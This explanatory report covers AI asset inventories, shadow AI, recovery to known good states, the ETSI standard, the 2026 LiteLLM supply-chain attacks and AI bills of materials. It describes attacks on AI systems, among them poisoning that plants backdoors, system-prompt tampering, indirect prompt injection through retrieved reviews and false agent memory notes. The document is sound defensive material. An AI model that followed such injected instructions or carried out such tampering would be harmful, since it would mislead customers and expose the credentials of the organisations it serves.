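# AI asset inventories, the detection of shadow AI, and recovery to a known good model state

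## What are AI assets, shadow AI and a known good state?

An AI inventory is an organisation's record of its AI assets, which are the models, data, prompts, software, credentials and outside services that its AI systems need to work as intended. It also records who owns each asset and how the assets depend on one another. Since 2023, security agencies and standards bodies have asked organisations to keep track of these assets and to be ready to restore an AI system to a trusted version after an attack. Recovery depends on the inventory because a company cannot restore the model, documents and settings its system ran on last month if it cannot tell which ones they were.

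Keeping an inventory of assets and restoring systems to a known good state are long-standing practices in ordinary IT. AI makes both harder because a system's behaviour depends not only on its code but also on the numbers a model learned, the documents it reads and instructions in plain English. An attacker can change any of these while leaving the code intact. Staff can also start using a new AI tool in minutes, with a browser and a personal account, without anyone recording it. Such unapproved use is called shadow AI. The main formal text on inventories and recovery is now *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard (EN 304 223) from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI).

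### The assets of a customer-service chatbot

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, gives the example of a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. Suppose the retailer built the chatbot on a hosted model, which an outside provider runs and the retailer reaches over the network. A customer asks the chatbot where a parcel is.

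The retailer's own code, which uses software libraries written by other people, receives the question. The code adds the system prompt, a standing set of instructions on tone and rules ("never promise a refund above £50"). It then searches the retrieval index, a store of the shop's help pages and policies. A second, smaller model, the embedding model, has already turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. A prompt template sets the order in which instructions, passages and question go to the hosted model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine the reply, while a few settings fix which version of the model answers and how long the reply may be.

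Help pages don't show where a parcel is, so the model calls a tool, in this case an order lookup. The code runs the lookup, using a credential for the orders database, and passes the result back to the model. An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and tools carry them out, so even this simple chatbot is an agent. If the chatbot gets the lookup through an MCP server (a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol), that server is also an asset.

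The retailer holds some of these assets and depends on others that it doesn't hold. The provider keeps the weights and the training data, except for any examples of its own that the retailer used to train the model further. The assets also depend on one another in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if somebody swaps the embedding model, the numbers in the index no longer match those of new questions, and the search returns the wrong passages even though no document has changed.

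Some definitions of "asset" are broader than others. The 2023 guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, published in full by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), also count user feedback, documentation, logs and assessments of how a model can fail. Such assessments matter because a written list of a chatbot's weaknesses is useful to an attacker. NCSC's *Asset management*, which is general guidance for IT, counts something as an asset if somebody must configure or manage it to keep the system secure, or if an incident could harm it. The system prompt meets the first criterion, and the customers' order records meet the second.

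### Shadow AI and shadow IT

The term "shadow IT" is older than "shadow AI". NCSC's *Shadow IT* guidance (July 2023) defines it as unknown assets that people use for an organisation's business and that asset management does not account for. Examples include work files in a personal cloud account and code in an unmanaged repository. A personal phone under a proper bring-your-own-device policy is not shadow IT, because the organisation knows about the phone and keeps some control over the data on it. An organisation cannot tell whether its shadow IT poses no danger or a critical one.

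The NCSC extended the idea to AI in a September 2026 blog post. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reported that the agency treats shadow AI as a form of shadow IT, meaning AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* instead defines it as people using AI tools for their work outside an official policy or approved approach.

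Shadow AI is AI use that the organisation has not approved, whereas shadow IT is defined as technology the organisation does not know about. The two conditions usually coincide, but a manager may know that the support team pastes complaints into a consumer chatbot, and that is still shadow AI if nobody approved it. A tool that the security team approved two years ago may also be missing from the inventory because nobody recorded it. The same product can be approved under the company's account and shadow AI under an employee's own.

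For the retailer, shadow AI might be a personal subscription that an employee uses to draft replies to customers, an open model that a developer downloaded to a test server, or an MCP server that somebody connected to the approved chatbot. The last case is awkward because an approved system now contains an unapproved part.

### How an AI system can be compromised

In this report, a compromise is an unauthorised change to an AI asset or unauthorised control of it. Recovery deals with attacks that have lasting effects on an asset. A customer who talks a chatbot into giving a rude answer has attacked it, but no asset is changed once the conversation ends, so there is nothing to restore.

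Data poisoning happens earliest, when an attacker plants harmful examples in the data from which a model will learn. Training then encodes their effect in the model's weights. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so the model passes ordinary tests. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The retailer could receive such a model from its provider without either of them knowing.

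An attacker with access to the place where a developer stores a model can also alter the weights directly or replace the whole file. This is easier to detect, because a hash, a short value computed from a file, in practice changes whenever the file does. If the developer publishes the hash of the finished weights, others can check their copies against it. The 2023 guidelines, in the text from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, advise computing hashes or digital signatures as soon as training ends. A model trained on poisoned data will still pass this check if nobody has changed the file since training.

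Loading a model file can run malicious code on the computer, because some file formats can hold program instructions as well as numbers. The same agencies therefore tell organisations to treat third-party models as untrusted code, scan them and open them in isolation. A malicious software package works in much the same way, and it reaches the chatbot through the libraries that the retailer's code depends on. In both cases, the attacker may steal credentials from the machine and leave the model unchanged.

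Changing the system prompt takes less skill than any of this. Anyone who can edit that text can delete the refund limit or tell the chatbot to send customers to a fraudulent payment page. The weights, code and index don't change, so a security team that checks only model files will find nothing wrong.

An attacker can also work through the retrieval index, though this is slower. If the retailer adds product reviews to the index, an attacker can write a review containing a false policy or a hidden instruction, and the search will pass that text to the model whenever a customer asks a matching question. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instruction arrives in material the system retrieved. An agent's memory, the notes it saves in one conversation and reads in later ones, has a similar weakness. One false note, such as "this customer has already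 passed the identity check", can affect every later session until somebody deletes it, even if the software is restarted.

### Backups and the known good state

A backup is a copy of data or software that an organisation keeps apart from the working system, so that the copy survives if that system is destroyed. A restore point is a saved version to which the system can return. Planners set two limits in advance. The recovery time objective is how long an outage may last, and the recovery point objective is how much recent work, measured in time, the organisation is prepared to lose.

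Suppose the retailer copies its retrieval index at 2 a.m. every day, and a disk fails at 8 p.m. Staff restore the 2 a.m. copy and lose 18 hours of edits. That loss is within a recovery point objective of 24 hours. To meet an objective of four hours, staff would have had to copy the index at least every four hours. With a recovery time objective of two hours, the chatbot must be answering customers again by 10 p.m.

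An undetected attack can cause a larger loss than the recovery objective allows. Suppose someone inserts a false refund policy into the index on the afternoon of 3 March and the retailer notices on 24 March. The time between a compromise and its discovery, here 21 days, is called the dwell time. Every nightly copy made since the attack contains the false policy, so the newest clean copy dates from the early morning of 3 March. Although the retailer has met its 24-hour objective every night, it must either lose three weeks of legitimate edits or sort through them by hand. If it had kept only two weeks of copies, none of them would be clean.

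A known good state is therefore a recorded version of the whole AI system that has been tested, can be trusted as a result, and can be restored. It has to cover the whole system because the parts work in combination. A system prompt from May, an index from June and a model version from July may each be sound but never have run together. It also has to be tested, because a backup can also copy faults that were already in the system. For a hosted model, the retailer can record which version answered on a given day but cannot store the weights, so it can return to that state only if the provider still offers that version. ETSI uses the phrase "known good state" without defining it, although the standard's list of terms includes "data poisoning" and "system prompt".

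### From the 2023 guidelines to the European Standard

The phrase "known good state" entered AI security guidance in November 2023. According to NCSC's *Introducing guidelines for secure AI system development*, the British agency published the guidelines with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 21 other agencies. The guidelines describe a well-run organisation and address it as "you". The text carried by the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives tracking and restoring equal weight in one sentence, which says that you know where your assets reside, have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version control and secure them, and "can restore to a known good state in the event of compromise".

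The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned this into numbered provisions. It consulted from May to August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January, is voluntary and has thirteen principles. Like standards bodies, it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Knowing where assets reside became a requirement to keep a comprehensive inventory. The Code also separated two measures that the 2023 guidance had put in a single sentence, requiring asset tracking but only recommending the restoration of a known good state.

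DSIT had intended from the start to hand the Code to ETSI as the basis of an international standard. ETSI announced the resulting technical specification, TS 104 223, on 23 April 2025 (ETSI). It renumbered the provisions on inventories and recovery but kept the UK wording (ETSI, 2025). The specification then became a European Standard, which requires wider consent, through a formal approval procedure that ran from 8 September 2025 until the standard was adopted on 8 December. The wording of these provisions did not change. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The UK Code was meant to be updated as well, and techUK, the British technology trade association, said in a January 2026 notice, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, that the update would come "soon".

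The "shall" requirements in a European Standard bind an organisation only if it claims to conform to the standard, or if a contract or regulator requires it to, because the standard is not itself a law.

### What the provisions require

ETSI assigns each provision to particular roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or AI system, a system operator deploys and runs it, and a data custodian controls permissions for the data and looks after its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The retailer in the example built its chatbot and runs it, so it is the developer and operator, and also the data custodian for its own help pages.

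| EN 304 223 | UK Code | Who | Verb | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1 | 5.1 | Developers, data custodians, operators | shall | Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets, including how they connect and depend on one another |
| 5.2.1-2 | 5.2 | Developers, data custodians, operators | shall | Have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure assets |
| 5.2.1-3 | 5.3 | Operators | shall | Tailor disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems |
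| 5.2.1-3.1 | 5.3.1 | Operators | should | Ensure that a known good state can be restored |
| 5.2.2-5 | 6.5 | Developers, operators | shall | Create, test and maintain plans for managing incidents and for recovery |

ETSI does not list the fields that an inventory entry must have or define "asset", so the organisation and its assessor must decide what "comprehensive" means. The bracketed text about interdependencies does rule out a bare list of model names. Under 5.2.1-2, the organisation must also be able to tell versions of an asset apart and confirm that a file is genuine. Without this, an inventory could record that a model exists but not whether it is still the same model.

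Provision 5.2.1-3 matters because an ordinary disaster recovery plan is designed for events such as fires and failed disks, so it calls for restoring the latest backup. If a poisoning attack went undetected for a long time, restoring that backup brings the attack back. Provision 5.2.2-5 extends the duty to developers and adds the word "test", so a written plan that has never been rehearsed does not satisfy it.

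ETSI requires operators to have a recovery plan and test it, but only recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. The two are compatible because an operator can recover without restoring the old system. Sotiropoulos suggests, for example, that a chatbot might switch to a second provider's model or fall back on scripted replies. Sotiropoulos also concedes that a known good state is hard to maintain for models that keep learning or change often, and that sometimes the only option is to train a new model. This difficulty may explain why ETSI made restoration a recommendation, though ETSI gives no reason. AI News (2026) missed the distinction when it summarised the standard in January, presenting a restorable known good state as part of what ETSI requires.

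None of these provisions uses the term "shadow AI", but commentators have connected it to the inventory. According to the same AI News article, the inventory helps to uncover shadow AI because IT leaders cannot secure models they do not know exist. The NCSC made much the same point in September 2026, in the line that gave ITPro its headline, *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. An inventory lets the retailer tell expected network traffic from unexpected traffic. If it lists one account with one AI provider and the network logs show traffic to three, the other two need explaining.

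The same list also records what the retailer would have to restore after an attack, so shadow AI makes recovery harder too. The NCSC pointed out in 2023 that an organisation cannot be sure anyone is backing up its shadow IT. If the support team relies on an assistant that one employee set up under a personal account, with its own prompts and documents, the recovery plan does not cover it, and the retailer may not find out until the assistant stops working.

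## Why does an organisation need a full list of its AI models and their dependencies?

On the first day of an incident, a security team often knows little more than the name of a bad component, such as a library version that steals passwords or a popular open model with a backdoor. The team then has to work out which of its own systems contain that component. It can look this up if it has a full list of its models and their dependencies. Otherwise, it has to question every department and search every machine, while the attacker may already be using what they stole.

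### Tracing a bad library through a payments firm

A hypothetical payments firm has two AI systems. A fraud model scores every card payment, and a support chatbot answers merchants' questions using a retrieval index. The firm trained the fraud model itself, starting from a downloaded open model, while an outside provider hosts the chatbot's model. Both systems rely on third-party libraries. One is a gateway library, which lets a program call models from many providers in the same way.

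In the table, a component "needs" another if it uses it while running or if the firm used it to make the component.

| Component | What it needs directly |
|---|---|
| Fraud-scoring service | Fraud model, data library |
| Fraud model | Open base model, training job |
| Training job | Labelling script, payment history, data library |
| Labelling script | Agent framework |
| Agent framework | Gateway library |
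| Support chatbot | Gateway library, hosted model, retrieval index, system prompt |
| Retrieval index | Index builder, help pages |
| Index builder | Gateway library, hosted embedding model |

These entries form a graph, with a link from each component to everything it depends on directly. To find what a bad component affects, the team follows the links backwards from it. Suppose attackers have compromised the gateway library. The chatbot, the index builder and the agent framework depend on it directly. The retrieval index depends on the index builder, and the labelling script depends on the agent framework. The training job depends on the labelling script, the fraud model on the training job, and the scoring service on the fraud model. No other components depend on these, so the search ends with eight components, including both AI systems.

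The fraud team might not have expected this, since its model never contacts an outside provider. But the labelling script uses a hosted model to sort merchants' fraud reports into categories for training. It calls that model through the agent framework, and the gateway library came with the framework.

The search gives the team eight things to check, but it doesn't prove that the attackers changed any of them. For example, if the index builder was running an older, clean version of the library, the team can remove it from the list.

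The list could easily omit the link from the agent framework to the gateway library, because nobody at the firm chose that library. The framework requires it, so the installer fetched it automatically. Programmers call this a transitive dependency. Without that link, the same search would find only the chatbot, the index builder and the retrieval index. The firm would clean up its chatbot and overlook the other five components, including the service that screens every payment.

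Some gaps do less damage. If the list instead lacked the chatbot's direct link to the gateway library, the search would still reach the chatbot through the retrieval index. A gap does the most damage when the missing link is the only connection to a whole branch, and the firm can't tell from the list alone which links are missing.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway library, twice in 2026. People install it about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public registry from which programmers install Python libraries.

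The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and through it they obtained a token for publishing on PyPI. On 24 March they uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to the registry, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They did not change the source code on GitHub. mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that an audit of the repository alone would have found nothing wrong.

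In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in LiteLLM's proxy, a server that manages an organisation's model accounts, and the code ran only when a program loaded the proxy. In 1.82.8, they added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware ran even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. The malware gathered SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On machines in a Kubernetes cluster (a group of computers that run software together), it also read the cluster's stored secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every computer in the cluster.

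A bug in the malware exposed the attack. An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, was using an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor, and the plugin had pulled in LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and so on until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

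Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* gives 46. PyPI, which runs the registry and quarantined the packages, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which would mean they were available until about 13:11 UTC. The difference matters to anyone searching old logs, because the scripts LiteLLM circulated to find the bad versions in build logs stopped at 12:44 UTC by default. If PyPI's figure is right, they would have missed almost the last half hour. In its written advice, LiteLLM was more cautious and treated anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 as possibly affected.

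PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were "unpinned", meaning that the user had not fixed a version and so received the newest one. FutureSearch checked every PyPI package that declared LiteLLM as a dependency and found that 88% of the 2,337 packages would have accepted a malicious version during the attack. The true number is higher because FutureSearch didn't trace packages that reach LiteLLM through another package, as the invented firm's labelling script does.

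Users could find out whether they were affected by using Python to check which version of LiteLLM they had installed, looking for the malicious startup file, or searching network logs for traffic to the attackers' two web addresses. Organisations often delete build machines after each job, so the build logs might be the only evidence left. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the software, were safe because it used fixed versions and never installed the malicious ones. LiteLLM also published hashes of the earlier releases it had audited, so that users could check their own copies.

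Mercor, a startup that supplies AI companies with training data, was the best-known victim. Fortune (2026) reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. Mercor did not confirm that claim. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* treated as established only that attackers had reached Mercor through the LiteLLM incident, that Mercor had contained the breach, and that at least one major client, Meta, had paused work. A class action over the breach affects more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

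### What a dependency list can and cannot do in such an attack

A list that included transitive dependencies would have shortened the search in March. Such a list can also show that an organisation is unaffected. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package. LiteLLM offers access to Mistral's models, but it calls Mistral's service directly over the web and has never installed that package. Because its developers knew this, they could tell users that they didn't need to do anything.

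The list would not have stopped or revealed the March attack, because a dependency list is useful only after somebody has identified the bad component. Software can automatically compare a list with public advisories, but the advisory for this attack, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), dates from 16:15 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the first upload. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore recent releases, such as those less than three days old. A cooldown would have kept out the March versions without a list, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless the organisation makes an exception for them.

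An inventory that covers only the products a company sells would also have missed FutureSearch's own case, in which the plugin was running in a code editor on an engineer's machine. Shadow AI hinders incident response in the same way. If an employee at the payments firm had installed such a plugin without telling anyone, the firm could have searched its entire list without error and still missed the infected laptop.

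Stolen credentials are a harder problem because a list of libraries shows which machines ran the bad package but not which passwords and keys those machines held. Suppose the payments firm's labelling script runs on a machine that also holds a key to the customer database. The attacker can now open the database, but a backwards search from the gateway library won't find it because the database doesn't depend on that library. To find it, the firm has to record which credentials each machine holds and what each credential opens, then follow those links forwards from the infected machine. Removing the library doesn't disable a key the attacker has already copied, so LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised and replace it.

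Attackers can use stolen keys quickly. In the second LiteLLM compromise, on 21 October 2026, within about four and a half hours of the upload they were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could reach. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users had downloaded the package about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz, and that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

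After the March attack, LiteLLM began to sign its Docker images. In October, however, LiteLLM's own release process built and signed the malicious version, 1.107.0, so a valid signature did not show that an image was safe. The public Docker images, which had been safe in March, now carried the malware too. The Korean summary *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) lists four image labels that delivered it between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC, including "latest" and "main-stable". An inventory entry with the image's hash would have shown that the software behind "latest" changed twice, while an entry that reads "LiteLLM, latest" would have looked the same before, during and after the attack.

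### Owners, patches, retirement and parent models

An inventory is also useful outside emergencies, for example to record who is responsible for each asset and can act on it. In October, LiteLLM had the malicious version frozen on PyPI by 13:23 UTC but needed until 14:20, or 7:20 a.m. in California, to remove the Docker images. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, attributes the delay to waking the people who had access to the Docker registry. Naming an owner but no deputy would not have prevented this delay.

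Patching depends on knowing which version runs where. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. LiteLLM's security notices also describe a separate flaw, disclosed later, in how its proxy checks keys. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, which include 1.82.6. A firm that followed the March advice and stayed on 1.82.6 was safe from the malware but exposed to the new flaw. An inventory with version numbers would have shown which systems still needed the update.

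Retiring a system means removing its access as well as switching it off. The October attack started with an experimental platform on which LiteLLM ran coding agents. On 27 May, someone at the company accidentally published the platform's master key in a public repository. Wang writes that the team soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a token with owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's code repositories. An inventory could have shown that an experiment had that much access, but it could not have revoked the key, which LiteLLM already knew it had to do.

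The list should also record which model each model was built from. Suppose researchers find a backdoor in the open model from which the payments firm built its fraud model. The fraud model may still contain the backdoor, because further training doesn't reliably remove one. But that training changes the weights, and therefore the hash, so a search for the open model's hash would not find the fraud model. The firm can trace the fraud model, and any others it built from the same source, only if it has recorded which model each came from.

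### Which duties are binding now

Legal duties are narrower than the European Standard's requirement for a comprehensive inventory. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, list the main contents required by Annex IV of the Act: the system's architecture and software components, how the provider trained and tested it, and the data used and their origin. They add that the Act does not require an AI bill of materials as such. The Act also requires providers to register most kinds of high-risk system in an EU database.

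As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the first group and August 2028 at the latest for the second, so a provider has to check the current timetable for its type of system. The payments firm may be outside these rules, because the Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and an ordinary support chatbot isn't on the high-risk list.

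If the firm operates in the EU, a financial regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, binds it more directly. The act has applied to payment institutions since January 2025. It requires them to keep inventories of their information and IT assets, map how the critical ones depend on one another, and maintain a register of contracts with outside technology providers. It covers both the fraud model and the contract for the hosted chatbot model, although it was not written with AI in mind.

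US federal rules on AI inventories apply to government agencies. An executive order of December 2020 told agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress made this a legal duty in 2022. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires agencies to update the list at least once a year, with exceptions for national security. Agencies list use cases, such as "sorting benefit claims", but need not record the libraries these depend on, so an agency could comply fully and still not know whether it was running LiteLLM on 24 March.

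### Cost and staleness

The usual objection to a full list is that it costs a lot to make and is soon out of date. Friedman and Leiserson want AI bills of materials to become normal practice, but they accept part of this objection. They criticise the 48 "minimum elements" that the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies proposed in 2026, because they consider some of the fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended to fill in consistently. They also warn that companies could spend heavily on collecting data that does little to manage risk.

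The March attack shows how quickly a list can become out of date. If the payments firm had not pinned its LiteLLM version, a list made at nine in the morning could have been correct, and a system built at eleven could have contained malware. No manual process can keep up with changes that fast, least of all an annual survey.

Supporters reply that software can generate much of the list. When a programmer builds an application, a tool can write a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package, including transitive dependencies. PyPI recommends lock files for security, and they also serve as the software part of an inventory with almost no extra work. If the firm creates one with every build and keeps the old ones, it can check after an attack what software was running at the time. Tools are less help with facts that only people know or that are recorded only in contracts,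 such as who owns the labelling script or which libraries the hosted model's provider uses.

Ranking systems by risk reduces the remaining work, since the firm can document some fully and others briefly. Friedman and Leiserson likewise favour a small common core that organisations extend over time. The firm should rank components by their importance to the business and also by the credentials and data they can reach. LiteLLM was worth attacking because it can reach the keys to an organisation's model accounts. Business importance alone can give the wrong ranking. It would put the payments firm's fraud-scoring service first and its labelling script near the bottom, even though the script is on a machine with a key to the customer database. Taking access into account would move the script close to the top.

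## What does an AI inventory record, and how complete are real ones?

An AI inventory covers a whole organisation, while an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of a single AI system's components. The AIBOM extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the parts of an ordinary program, so official documents also call it an "SBOM for AI". The hypothetical payments firm, which runs a fraud-scoring service and a support chatbot, would keep one inventory and two AIBOMs.

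The inventory entry for the fraud-scoring service can be short because the service's AIBOM holds the technical detail. The entry lists the service's purpose, its owner and a deputy, its approver, the machines it runs on, the credentials it holds, the date of the last check, and the serial number and version of the current AIBOM. When the firm retrains the model, it creates a new AIBOM and updates the reference in the entry. It keeps the old AIBOM because it may have to restore the version that file describes.

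In an incident involving a bad library, the security team searches the AIBOMs to find which systems contain it, then looks up those systems' owners in the inventory.

### The G7's seven clusters

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*, a detailed list of what an AIBOM should contain. The list divides the elements into seven groups, called clusters, and is meant to supplement an ordinary SBOM. The table below applies the clusters to the payments firm's fraud model and the service around it, with invented entries.

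| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Sample entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM itself | Author: machine-learning team; version 1.0.0; format: CycloneDX 1.6; signed; made after the build, 12 June 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| System | 9 | The whole system, its parts and data flows | Fraud-scoring service 4.2; takes in a card payment and returns a score from 0 to 100; near real time; finance |
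| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin and training | Fraud model 4.2; SHA-256 hash 9f2c…; derived from open base model 1.1; supervised fine-tuning |
| Datasets | 10 | The data used over the model's life | Payment history, January 2024 to May 2026; hash 41be…; personal and financial data; labelled by labelling script 2.0 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Python 3.12; data library 2.3; link to hardware list |
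| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, known flaws | Encryption; role-based access; link to list of known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security tests and day-to-day operation | Result of robustness test; uptime 99.9%; typical delay 40 milliseconds |

The metadata element "generation context" shows whether the author made the AIBOM before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a program that can run. In the LiteLLM attack of March 2026, an AIBOM made from a program's source code might have shown only that the program needed some version of LiteLLM, while one made after the build would have shown that the installer had fetched the malicious version 1.82.8.

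Another metadata element, the dependency relationship, shows whether one component includes another or derives from it. Software can follow these links to build a graph like the one the payments firm used to trace the gateway library. The G7 text also suggests naming a model's predecessor in the "model description", alongside its capabilities and weaknesses. The firm should also record the predecessor as a link, because a program can't reliably find it in free text.

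The G7 list has no specific element for the system prompt. The firm could enter its chatbot's prompt as a system component, with a hash, but someone using the list might not think to do so. The list also does not cover credentials or the person at the firm responsible for the system, so the firm has to record these in its inventory.

### How CycloneDX and SPDX encode a record

The G7 agencies chose the contents of an AIBOM but not its file format. Most organisations that exchange SBOMs use either SPDX, which dates from 2011, or CycloneDX, which the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, first released in 2018. Both have since become international standards. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that CycloneDX added fields for data and for model cards in version 1.5, in June 2023. A model card is a publisher's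 summary of what a model is for, how it was trained and where it fails. SPDX added fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, in 2024.

A shortened CycloneDX record of the fraud model could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:3e671687-…",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "bom-ref": "fraud-model-4.2",
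    "name": "fraud-model",
    "version": "4.2",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c…"}],
    "pedigree": {"ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "open-base-model",
      "version": "1.1"}]},
    "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{"ref": "payment-history-2026-05"}]}}
  }],
  "dependencies": [{
    "ref": "fraud-scoring-service",
    "dependsOn": ["fraud-model-4.2", "data-library-2.3"]}]
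}
```

The first four lines identify the file, and the inventory entry refers to the serial number and version given there. The "pedigree" field names the base model the firm used to build its own, so a search for a backdoored base model will also find the fraud model. The last lines record two of the links in the dependency graph.

SPDX records much the same information but arranges it differently. It describes the model, the dataset and each library as separate elements, then connects them with labelled relationships. For example, a "trained on" relationship would link the fraud model to the payment history, and a "depends on" relationship would link the scoring service to the model.

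The chatbot's AIBOM is harder to complete because an outside provider runs its model. In CycloneDX, the firm can list the hosted model as a service, giving the provider's name, the web address the chatbot calls and the kinds of data sent in each direction. It can add the model's exact version if the provider discloses it, but it can't compute a hash of weights it doesn't hold. The G7 guidance is to enter the hash as unknown, and to do the same for the version number if the producer doesn't supply it.

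Many entries will be unknown because, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, many of the companies behind the largest commercial models treat their training data and the earlier models they built on as trade secrets. The gaps will therefore be widest for the models that most organisations use. Friedman and Leiserson propose keeping the fields for this information in the AIBOM anyway and recording each gap as a "known unknown".

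Recording training data as "unknown" is more useful than leaving the field blank, which could also mean that nobody looked. If researchers discover that an attacker has poisoned a popular public dataset, the firm can search its AIBOMs for models trained on that dataset, then for models whose training data is unknown, and ask the providers of the second group whether they used it. CycloneDX lets an author mark a list of parts as complete, incomplete or unknown. SPDX has separate values for "none" and "no assertion", but authors may use "no assertion" without having tried to find out, so the firm should also record whether it has asked the provider.

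### The dispute over minimum elements

Friedman and Leiserson find it hard to see the G7 list as a minimum. They compare it with the 2021 list of minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published after open discussions with software companies, security researchers and open-source developers. The G7 agencies developed their list without such broad participation, and they state that the elements "are not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson count 48 elements in the G7 list, but the lists in the document add up to 50.

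Buyers can turn a voluntary list into a baseline by writing it into their contracts, so the objection that the list is voluntary is not decisive. The complaint about vague definitions is stronger. Two engineers who record the fraud model's SHA-256 hash will write down the same characters. If they record its "security controls", one may write "encryption, access control" while the other attaches a ten-page policy, and no program could compare the two. Friedman and Leiserson see a similar problem with "model input-output properties", and expect some elements to need a good deal of standards work before different organisations can fill them in consistently.

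They propose instead a smaller core of fields on top of a complete SBOM. Their draft wording for legislators lists 21 fields for officials to consider, twelve for datasets and nine for models. Most concern identity and origin, such as name, version, supplier, licence and parent model. None covers performance or security controls. The dataset fields include a version or date, which the G7 list lacks. This would help a firm work out whether it trained a model before or after somebody tampered with the data.

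Even some of this core information is hard to record. Friedman and Leiserson concede that a dataset's original sources, parent datasets, country of origin and processing history are much harder to record consistently than its name or licence. They ask for an "integrity reference" rather than require a hash of each dataset, because a hash is hard to compute for a very large collection or a shared document folder.

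Friedman and Leiserson do not want to wait until everyone agrees on the fields. In the meantime, buyers and regulators could require suppliers to know what is in their AI systems and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of custom-built software and the third-party components inside it, without specifying the details to record. The payments firm would already have to follow this rule because it handles card data. Friedman and Leiserson suggest extending such rules to models and datasets. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that customers would never see the inventory and would have to trust the supplier's word that it exists and is good enough.

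The G7 agencies call their list a first step and expect to expand it. They also write that an AIBOM is not enough to secure a supply chain unless organisations connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

The agencies considered an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how far it can make decisions by itself, but left it out. They agreed that it would help in judging how much damage a compromise could do, but noted that different countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as through safety rules. If the payments firm's fraud model only flags payments for human review, an attacker who controls it can waste the staff's time or hide a fraud from them. If the service also blocks cards automatically, the attacker can stop thousands of customers from paying. Both versions of the service could have identical entries for their model, data and libraries.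 The firm could record the difference in SPDX's autonomy field or in its own inventory.

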